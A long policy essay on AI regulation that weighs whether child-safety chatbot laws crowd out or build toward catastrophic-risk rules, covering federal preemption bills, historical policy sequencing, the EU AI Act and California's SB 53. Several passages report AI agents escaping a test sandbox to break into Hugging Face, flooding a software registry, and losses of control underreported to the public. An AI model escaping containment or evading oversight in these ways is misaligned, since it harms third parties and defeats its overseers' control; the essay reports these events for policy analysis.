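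This was an open political trade, almost exactly the one Blackburn had described a year earlier, but it is unclear what the White House would have received. The spokesperson said only that the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". That description fits a package that overrides SB 53, and equally one that leaves SB 53 alone and overrides Colorado's law on biased decisions. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* reports that the package would have blocked state AI regulation for three years, but Axios attributes the three-year term to the separate Obernolte–Trahan draft. These reports therefore don't prove that the package was an attempt to exchange frontier laws for child-safety laws.

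The White House also looked for support outside Congress. Zweifel-Keegan reports that officials met with conservative advocacy groups, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and with RAINN, a nonpartisan organization that works against sexual violence. They met separately with technology companies. Attendees said the White House was eager to build a package that could pass both chambers.

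Adding child-safety measures to the preemption package brought new opponents as well as new supporters. The Next Web reports that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that KOSA would give the FTC power over lawful speech and that age checks would end anonymous use of the internet. A senator who supported preemption might have voted against the package because of these objections.

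Meanwhile, the House dealt with child safety in a separate bill, the KIDS Act. Staff for the Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat held their first serious talks on it in June, and the House passed it on June 29. The two parties had disagreed about preemption there too, but a bill about children would most obviously preempt state laws about children. If the final law set a ceiling on state chatbot rules, it could replace rules as strict as SB 1119's with a requirement to disclose that the chatbot is AI. That would repeat the cigarette precedent fairly closely, and it would harm children without affecting SB 53.

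The vote also gave Blackburn's allies less reason to accept the proposed trade, because it showed that the House could pass a child-safety package without overriding frontier laws. The White House could still offer the duty of care that KOSA's supporters wanted, which the House bill lacked.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July. Its preemption section, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerned with catastrophic risk:

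1. telling the public or the state how a developer manages the risk and what its tests found;
2. audits and other checks by outsiders;
3. reports of safety incidents.

The bill then lists powers that states would keep, including the power to protect minors from AI harms through measures such as rules on self-harm content, age verification and parental controls. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the intended targets of preemption. The bill would clearly override frontier laws and spare child-safety laws, whereas Blackburn's package leaves this in doubt.

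The exact reach of the federal bill's preemption is less certain. The word "new" could refer only to duties that states adopt after the bill passes, although the summary shows that the sponsors also meant existing laws. SB 53's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers falls outside the three areas and would probably survive. That protection matters because the federal bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. A state could apparently still require developers to be able to shut down their models, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a requirement is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A developer would no doubt argue in court that it conflicts with the federal scheme.

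The July bill also dropped the draft's three-year limit on preemption, which Trahan's office had defended as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. The cigarette acts suggest that an expiry date can keep Congress engaged, since the 1969 deadline led to a law banning broadcast advertising. They also suggest that the industry will use such a deadline to seek broader preemption, because that law widened the preemption of state rules.

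Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a September committee vote and new language on containing models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan instead published a summary of a revised bill on November 19. The revision turns the ceiling into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive.

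The same day, two Democrats and a Republican released the outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to produce safety frameworks and incident reports, and would give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy, the Republican, stressed that it would let Utah and other states set their own safeguards.

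### The case for one national rule

A developer is unlikely to train one frontier model for Illinois and another for Texas, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Developers also have to reconcile the states' different definitions and reporting deadlines, which takes staff time that could go to safety work.

The federal government can also do things that a state can't do well, partly because it has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, which had been receiving $15 million. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI and considered it a serious response to national security risks.

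The July bill went well beyond SB 53. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. If Congress enacted and enforced all this, oversight would probably be stronger than under the three state laws, even with preemption barring stricter state rules.

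The economic argument for preemption is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws as a whole, whereas SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 apply to a few very large companies and have much in common, so removing them would do little to speed up AI adoption by a hospital or a small manufacturer.

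A ceiling also makes the rules depend on one government. The July bill gave officials 180 days after enactment to write regulations, but its preemption section included no delay, so states could have lost powers before the federal rules were ready. A federal standard can also go almost unused, as the one for refineries did before Texas City. The sponsors partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law. But attorneys general can enforce only the duties Congress has written, and if a new danger appeared, no state could require developers to disclose more about it.

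A federal floor avoids that problem but gives up uniformity. Developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, which is the main thing the industry wants to escape. One compromise would be a ceiling that takes effect only when the federal duties are in force and expires after a few years.

### Did child safety endanger frontier laws or protect them?

The case that it endangered them rests mainly on the exemptions. Once legislators knew that overriding child-safety laws would be unpopular, they exempted those laws and tried to override the rest. The December order and the July bill both did this. A child-safety group could read the FRONTIER Act, see that the laws it supported were exempt, and reasonably spend its time elsewhere.

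Cruz also gave one direct sign of competition for time when he cancelled a committee session on AI legislation planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That makes it more likely that the child-safety bills delayed work on catastrophic risk than the dates of the August votes alone would suggest. But the bill senators discussed in September would itself have overridden some state laws, so delaying it postponed a possible federal gain but kept those laws in force.

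However, the 2025 moratorium, the broadest threat to frontier laws, failed when a senator concerned about children withdrew her support. California enacted SB 53 three months later, and New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. If the moratorium had survived, later bills might have had few frontier laws to override.

There is less evidence that child-safety groups also blocked the 2026 trade. Some of them, such as Common Sense Media, had opposed the 2025 moratorium. In June 2026, however, Axios described the opponents of the Obernolte–Trahan draft as groups that wanted states to be free to regulate, and the objectors The Next Web identified in the Blackburn talks were defending free speech. The White House was trying to win over child-safety groups, and some of them might have accepted a good enough offer. The talks could also have failed because the election was approaching and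 the two chambers wanted different versions of KOSA.

It is hard to say what would have happened without any state child-safety laws, because supporters of preemption would have had fewer popular laws to exempt but also fewer opponents to win over. Up to December 2026, concern for children has probably protected frontier laws more than it has endangered them. That judgement depends heavily on one senator changing their mind in 2025, and a single bill that paired KOSA with a ceiling on frontier rules could reverse it.

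Child-safety advocates could make such a bill less likely by insisting that any preemption clause in a child-safety law apply only to child-safety rules. They could also refuse to endorse a package until its full text is public. Without the text, they can't tell which laws it would override, even if they are promised that the preemption is not "blanket."

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority. Broadband Breakfast suggests that the industry might now offer audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections in exchange for preemption. All three are features of catastrophic-risk rules, so the next bargain may not involve child safety.

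## Capacity building: when narrow rules lead to broader ones

The defeat of the 2025 moratorium left states free to pass frontier laws. On the capacity-building claim, narrow rules also help to bring such laws about, and they could do so in at least five ways:

- Lawmakers fund an agency to enforce it, and the agency's staff get to know the companies.
- Companies file reports, which reveal problems that nobody was looking for.
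- Engineers, lawyers and auditors learn skills that a later law will need.
- Compliance becomes cheaper, so companies have less reason to fight the next law.
- Some groups come to benefit from stricter law and lobby for it.

The most developed research on these mechanisms concerns climate policy. Political scientists in that field use the term "policy sequencing" for deliberately using early policies to make later ones possible.

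### How California got a carbon market

Many economists consider a carbon price the cheapest way to cut emissions, but it imposes obvious costs on powerful industries, and few organized groups gain from it at first. In 2015 the political scientist Jonas Meckling and his co-authors advised governments to start instead with benefits such as subsidies and tax rebates for clean energy. Meckling explains in CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015) that coalitions for cutting emissions grow stronger as green industries form and expand. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls the result a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey, in which the industry supports more ambitious policy and that policy makes the industry grow further.

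Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018) developed a more general model in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*. They consider several barriers to strict policy: high costs, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will free-ride. They advise governments to work out which barrier will block their next policy and choose a current policy that lowers it.

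California is one of their examples. In 2002 the state required its large utilities to get 20 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2017, which gave wind and solar companies a guaranteed market. A 2006 law, AB 32, then required the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. Oil refiners paid for a ballot measure that would have suspended AB 32 until unemployment fell far below its level at the time. Their opponents, who included clean-energy investors, outspent them, and in November 2010 about 62 percent of voters rejected the measure. The state's carbon market began limiting emissions from power plants and large factories in 2013.

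California created the agency that runs this market, the California Air Resources Board, in 1967 to fight smog. By 2006 it had decades of experience measuring pollution and writing rules for the companies responsible. People hired to deal with a visible harm went on to regulate a much less visible one, which is the kind of result supporters of chatbot laws hope for. It helped that smog and carbon dioxide come from many of the same chimneys and exhaust pipes.

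California's voters might have supported AB 32 without a clean-energy industry, and the price of solar panels fell mainly because of demand and manufacturing elsewhere. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They found policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing throughout their data. California is not an isolated case, then, but the order of the policies doesn't prove that the early ones caused the later ones. Governments would probably leave the least popular policy until last even if subsidies did nothing to make it more popular.

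Sequencing can also go wrong. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, warn of excess rent capture, where favoured groups profit unduly from a policy, and lock-in, where early choices become hard to change.

Few groups that gain from a chatbot law would also gain from a frontier law. A company that sells age checks benefits from stricter child-safety rules but has nothing to sell a developer trying to reduce the risk from pathogens. Auditors are the main exception. SB 1119 requires audits of companion chatbots and Illinois's frontier law requires audits of developers, so one firm could sell both and lobby for more of each. But the firm would also profit from audits that are easy to carry out, much as personnel managers gained from grievance procedures whether or not the procedures reduced discrimination.

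### Drug law, 1906 to 1962

American drug law grew from a rule about labels into one of the strictest systems of product approval. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 followed Upton Sinclair's novel about the meatpacking industry and magazine exposés of fraudulent medicines. It banned adulterated and falsely labelled drugs and required labels to disclose certain ingredients, including alcohol, opium and cocaine. A company could still sell an untested and dangerous drug if the label was accurate.

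Companies soon advertised their compliance by printing "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act" on their packages. The phrase meant only that the manufacturer had promised to obey the law, but buyers thought the government had examined and approved the product, so officials later banned it. This is close to the inference in premise 2, since people took compliance with a labeling rule as proof that the medicine was good.

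The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grew out of the bureau that enforced the 1906 act, and in 1933 it backed a much stronger bill. Congress had still not passed the bill in the autumn of 1937, when a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

No rule required the company to test the medicine for safety. The FDA could seize it only because the label was false, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. The agency's field force of 239 inspectors and chemists tracked down almost all of the 240 gallons the company had made. A government report to Congress that November described the deaths and recommended that officials control new drugs before they were sold. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a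 company to submit evidence of a new drug's safety and allowed it to start selling the drug if the FDA did not object in time.

The next expansion came in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry and its prices since 1959, but by June 1962 his colleagues had weakened his bill. In July the press reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In October Congress passed a stronger bill, which required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. Although thalidomide was a failure of safety, the main new duty was to prove efficacy, because that idea was already in Kefauver's bill.

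Congress strengthened drug laws in 1938 and 1962 only after disasters, despite years of campaigning. Existing institutions supplied a bill for Congress to strengthen, a detailed account of what had gone wrong, and staff who could enforce the new law. They also limited the damage, since Kelsey could not have stopped general sales of thalidomide without the 1938 act. But the first improvement took 32 years and the second took another 24, and AI oversight that developed this slowly could come too late.

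### Chemicals law, 1976 to 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also gave an agency, the EPA, powers that could be expanded, but Congress did not substantially strengthen the act's core rules for 40 years. Because the act was already broad, covering most industrial chemicals, it tests a more general capacity-building claim, that a weak law tends to grow stronger once an agency exists to enforce it.

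The act let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without a safety review. The EPA usually had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order tests, which was difficult without test data. To restrict a chemical, the agency had to prove an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. The agency did not complete another ban on an existing chemical before Congress changed the law.

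The EPA had staff and plenty of time, but the act made it hard to collect evidence or win cases that could have shown Congress what a stronger law might do. Disasters also did less to strengthen the law than they had with drugs, because many chemical injuries, such as cancers, appear years after exposure and are hard to trace to one product. Congress did respond to the sudden disaster at Bhopal, but with a separate law in 1986 that created the Toxics Release Inventory and left the 1976 act's weak powers in place.

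Much of the pressure for reform eventually came from several states that had restricted chemicals themselves and from the EU, which had adopted a stricter system in 2006. Manufacturers wanted a single national standard, and the 2016 amendments partly preempted state laws. In return, the amendments stopped requiring the EPA to choose the least burdensome remedy and required it to review chemicals already in use.

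The two histories differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but they suggest that an early law is more useful if its enforcers can investigate. Under SB 243, California gets a yearly count of crisis referrals but no inspectors, so the state will learn little from it. The state should learn more from SB 1119's audits and public prosecutors. AI incidents such as the July break-ins are also easier to trace to one company than most cancers are, which may make them easier to use as arguments for reform. But relying on a disaster to prompt reform is a poor strategy for catastrophic risk, because the first AI disaster could be far worse than the elixir disaster.

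### States with chatbot laws and frontier laws

Premise 4 is that catastrophic-risk oversight would be stronger without narrow rules. If narrow rules always blocked such oversight, no state would have both kinds of law. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, counted 11 states with chatbot laws in June 2026 and a Hawaii bill awaiting the governor's signature. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify Illinois as the third state with a frontier law. The table also includes some earlier laws on other AI harms but omits most laws on deepfakes and hiring.

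| State | Chatbot and other narrow AI laws | Frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| California | Undisclosed bots in sales and elections, September 2018; companion chatbots, October 2025 | September 29, 2025 |
| New York | Companion chatbots, May 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 2026 |
| Illinois | AI analysis of video job interviews, August 2019; AI therapy, August 2025 | July 6, 2026 |
| Colorado | Biased automated decisions, May 2024; chatbots, by June 2026 | None |
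| Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Washington | Companion chatbots, by June 2026 | None |
| Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | Companion chatbots, by June 2026 | None |
| Utah | Disclosure of generative AI, March 2024 | None; a 2026 bill failed |
| Maine | Chatbot disclosure, June 2025 | None |
| Texas | Several harmful uses of AI, June 2025 | None |

Illinois is the clearest counterexample. It passed two narrow laws and then a frontier law that, unlike California's and New York's, requires independent audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates of the earlier frontier laws had tried and failed to get this requirement. Illinois also acted before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. So broader oversight doesn't always require a publicized disaster first, although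 drug law seemed to need one.

The table can't show that narrow laws helped. Two of the 11 states with chatbot laws on Eichen and Leong's list have frontier laws, compared with one of the other 39. But if the three states with frontier laws had been chosen at random, at least two would have been among those 11 about 12 percent of the time. Defining narrow laws more broadly doesn't help, because most states have at least a deepfake law, which leaves few states without a narrow law for comparison.

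The three frontier laws are not independent tests either. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York amended its law to align it with California's, and *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) reports that Illinois's law has much in common with both. The three states also share a political climate, since Democrats control the governor's office and the legislature in each.

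Support for chatbot laws is broader. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that these laws have advanced in both red and blue states, including Idaho and Nebraska. So far this support has not produced a frontier law in any Republican-led state. Utah's attempt to pass one failed after the White House opposed it, and nothing suggests that legislators there thought their disclosure law had already dealt with AI.

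The frontier laws seem to owe little to the campaign for chatbot laws. Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's frontier law, SB 53, while Senator Steve Padilla wrote its companion chatbot law, SB 243. Wiener had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before either California or New York had a companion chatbot law. SB 53 more likely came from his experience with that vetoed bill than from California's regulation of chatbots.

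The evidence of sequencing is better for rules on the same harm. A developer that has written a safety framework for California can reuse most of it in Illinois, so each additional law is easier to comply with. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed Illinois's bill. This fits the mechanism, but a company might also endorse a state bill in the hope that Congress will copy it instead of passing something stricter.

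Child-safety law has tightened in the same way. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Eleven months later he signed SB 1119, which is much stricter than SB 243. SB 243 may have made the veto easier, but it did not prevent a stricter law for long.

Campaigners against the moratorium had a chatbot law to defend. Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, by a teenage advocate in New York, urged senators to oppose the moratorium because it could halt state protections, including the companion chatbot law New York had just enacted.

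The strong version of premise 4, that a narrow law always blocks a broad one, is therefore false. Chatbot laws could still have reduced support for frontier laws in states that have no frontier law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a frontier bill in Massachusetts, which was not on Eichen and Leong's list of chatbot states. If Massachusetts passes its bill well before Oregon or Washington passes a frontier law, premise 4 will look somewhat more plausible, because all three states have Democratic legislatures but only Oregon and Washington were on that list. A few such comparisons could mislead, so it would help to interview legislators about why they dropped frontier bills.

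### How the EU AI Act came to cover frontier models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI. The proposal banned a few and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit scoring. It did not properly cover models that could do many things. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators added duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risks, which include weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The act became law in 2024.

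Because the AI Act was still unfinished, legislators could add the duties on general-purpose models to it. A separate proposal would have had to start from the beginning, and the Act itself took more than three years. But the rules on uses had not taken effect, so they had produced no inspectors or incident reports to learn from. The general-purpose model duties have applied since August 2025, while most of the high-risk rules still do not. Legislators broadened the bill before anyone had enforced it, so this case is only weak evidence that enforcing a narrow rule builds the capacity for a broad one.

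The act's origin also caused a problem that resembles lock-in. Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, but the legal definition of a serious incident was written for AI products with particular uses. It covers deaths, serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that legislators never adapted this definition to models. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no physical damage, so on a literal reading OpenAI may not have had to report it.

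The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages. Uncertainty about the definition may be one reason it did not report the May incident.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that it can commission independent evaluations,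 with access to source code. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office also has a whistleblower tool and the support of a panel of 60 independent experts.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies by early December, though a spokesperson said only that it was still assessing their replies. The act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. The investigations would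 show how far the office's powers extend to unreleased models.

The office also needs the skill to use its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders that called for more capacity to verify what companies report about computing power and test results. The office would learn little about either by checking that an employer has audited its hiring software.

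### The 2026 changes to the high-risk rules

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI but not the duties for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rules for uses such as hiring will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

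The regulation did make a small change to the rules on general-purpose models. The new wording omits the Commission's power to approve a voluntary code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. Companies that have not signed a code must still meet the underlying duties.

The same regulation added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on December 2. EU legislators delayed some rules on specific harms, added others and left the frontier duties almost untouched. This is evidence against the idea that every new narrow rule weakens frontier oversight, though it can't show how strong those duties would have been if legislators had worked on nothing else.

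A trade-off could still appear inside the AI Office. The regulation makes the office the sole supervisor of most AI products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Its staff could therefore learn about a company from both its consumer chatbot and its frontier models. California will have less of this advantage because it sends chatbot reports to its suicide prevention office and frontier reports to its emergency office.

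But the AI Office could repeat OSHA's mistake, especially because members of the public can file complaints about chatbots through an online form. The regulation requires adequate resources for the office, but the EU's normal budget process determines the amount.

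## Whether catastrophic-risk laws escape symbolic compliance

Crowding out a law does harm only if that law would have done some good. Under Premise 5, it would, because catastrophic-risk oversight restrains dangerous capabilities once a government adopts it. The three state frontier laws rely mainly on safety frameworks that developers write and publish themselves. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around this approach and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. If developers can satisfy such laws with documents that change little in practice, the public would lose little if a chatbot law displaced one.

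### The laws in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped this ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and made the act similar to California's SB 53.

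Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that it passed the state House unanimously and that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. New York and Illinois both use California's thresholds for frontier models and large developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describe the other main terms:

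| | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for registration and whistleblower rules; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same |
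| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2028, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | None | No retaliation; large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel |
| Equivalence clause | A developer may instead follow a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent | The same, but the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous |

An equivalence clause saves developers from doing the same work twice, but it makes the strength of the state's law depend on how strictly officials judge equivalence. Illinois's extra condition bars officials from accepting a federal standard that doesn't require audits.

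### The conditions for legal endogeneity

Employers were able to shape what employment law meant in practice, a process called legal endogeneity, because the law was ambiguous, its results were hard to measure, and the professionals who advised employers benefited when compliance meant adding a procedure. Frontier AI laws meet all three conditions at least as fully.

Judges took decades to treat grievance procedures as signs of fairness, but SB 53 made the developer's own framework part of the legal standard from the start. A developer that promises less therefore has fewer commitments it can break. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter on paper, because a signatory's framework must meet specified criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this comparison and adds that what counts as violating a framework in California is legally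 unclear.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger points. Illinois's law would permit such changes, provided the developer published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

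Outcomes are harder to measure here than they were for discrimination, because the harms these laws define have not yet happened. Suppose a good framework would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. The benefit would be large, but the chance of a year without a catastrophe would only rise from 98 percent to 99 percent. A regulator can learn more from frequent events, such as models escaping from test environments. These are like the leaks at Texas City, which increased while the injury rate fell.

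The law firm Latham & Watkins already suggests that developers might appoint a chief AI safety officer, set up board oversight and document how staff escalate incidents, so that their governance can "withstand an auditor's scrutiny". This is sensible advice, and an officer with real authority could prevent an accident. But personnel managers recommended grievance procedures for much the same reason, and an auditor can check far more easily that a developer has a safety officer than whether anyone acts on the officer's advice.

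The people who interpret frontier laws also move between the state and the companies. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote a report on how to implement SB 53. They say that since working on it, one writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves bring expertise to the state, and they are hard to avoid because few people understand both frontier models and regulation. But they could also spread companies' ideas of compliance without any lobbying.

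### California's first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers have published frameworks and release safety reports with new models. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older, voluntary safety policy. A company with both documents can put stricter promises in the voluntary one without making them enforceable.

Another California disclosure law, AB 2013, is a discouraging precedent. It requires companies to describe the data they use to train generative AI. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that the major companies had all posted some disclosure. OpenAI's document was short and general, and Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. The companies had complied, at least in form, but a reader would learn little from their disclosures about what any one model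 was trained on.

The first public accusation of a breach of SB 53 came within six weeks. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

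OpenAI may have been right about what it meant by the rule, but it also wrote it, clarified it in a document released with the model, and chose the tests that determined whether the rule applied. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty has become public.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not have to report the incident to California. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and KQED notes that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy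 committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this uncertainty. It argued that the law provided no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects, so whistleblowers may help less than legislators intended.

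OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which also gave it a chance to influence what the law would mean. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Its proposed definition of a serious incident included conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise confidential information. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not OpenAI's agents flooding a public software registry with packages in May, since that need not expose anything confidential.

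### A lawsuit under older laws

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its title, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The alleged conduct resembles what SB 53 forbids. Since the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, a breach of SB 53 could also become part of the case.

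California is seeking court orders as well as money, and the orders would probably matter more. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court counted 80 violations against each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, and reach a much larger sum.

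The suit suggests that a law need not target catastrophic risk to reach catastrophic-risk conduct. Broad laws that protect consumers and neighbours from many kinds of misconduct gave the state a claim when its frontier law had not even required a report. They also gave it subpoenas, which revealed the gap between 80 incidents and 27. Neither of these broad laws is a narrow harm rule, so the suit doesn't show that SB 243 would have helped.

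Private groups are using the unfair competition law too. The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of their frontier models. The plaintiffs include Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI. Supporters of capacity building hope for this kind of coalition, though it might have formed without any chatbot law.

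### Are precise consumer rules harder to satisfy symbolically?

A critic of frontier laws can argue that if vague laws invite symbolic compliance, SB 53 should suffer from it more than SB 243, whose duties are precise. SB 243's break reminders are easy to check, but nobody outside OpenAI could settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards, and OpenAI itself had to rely on indirect tests.

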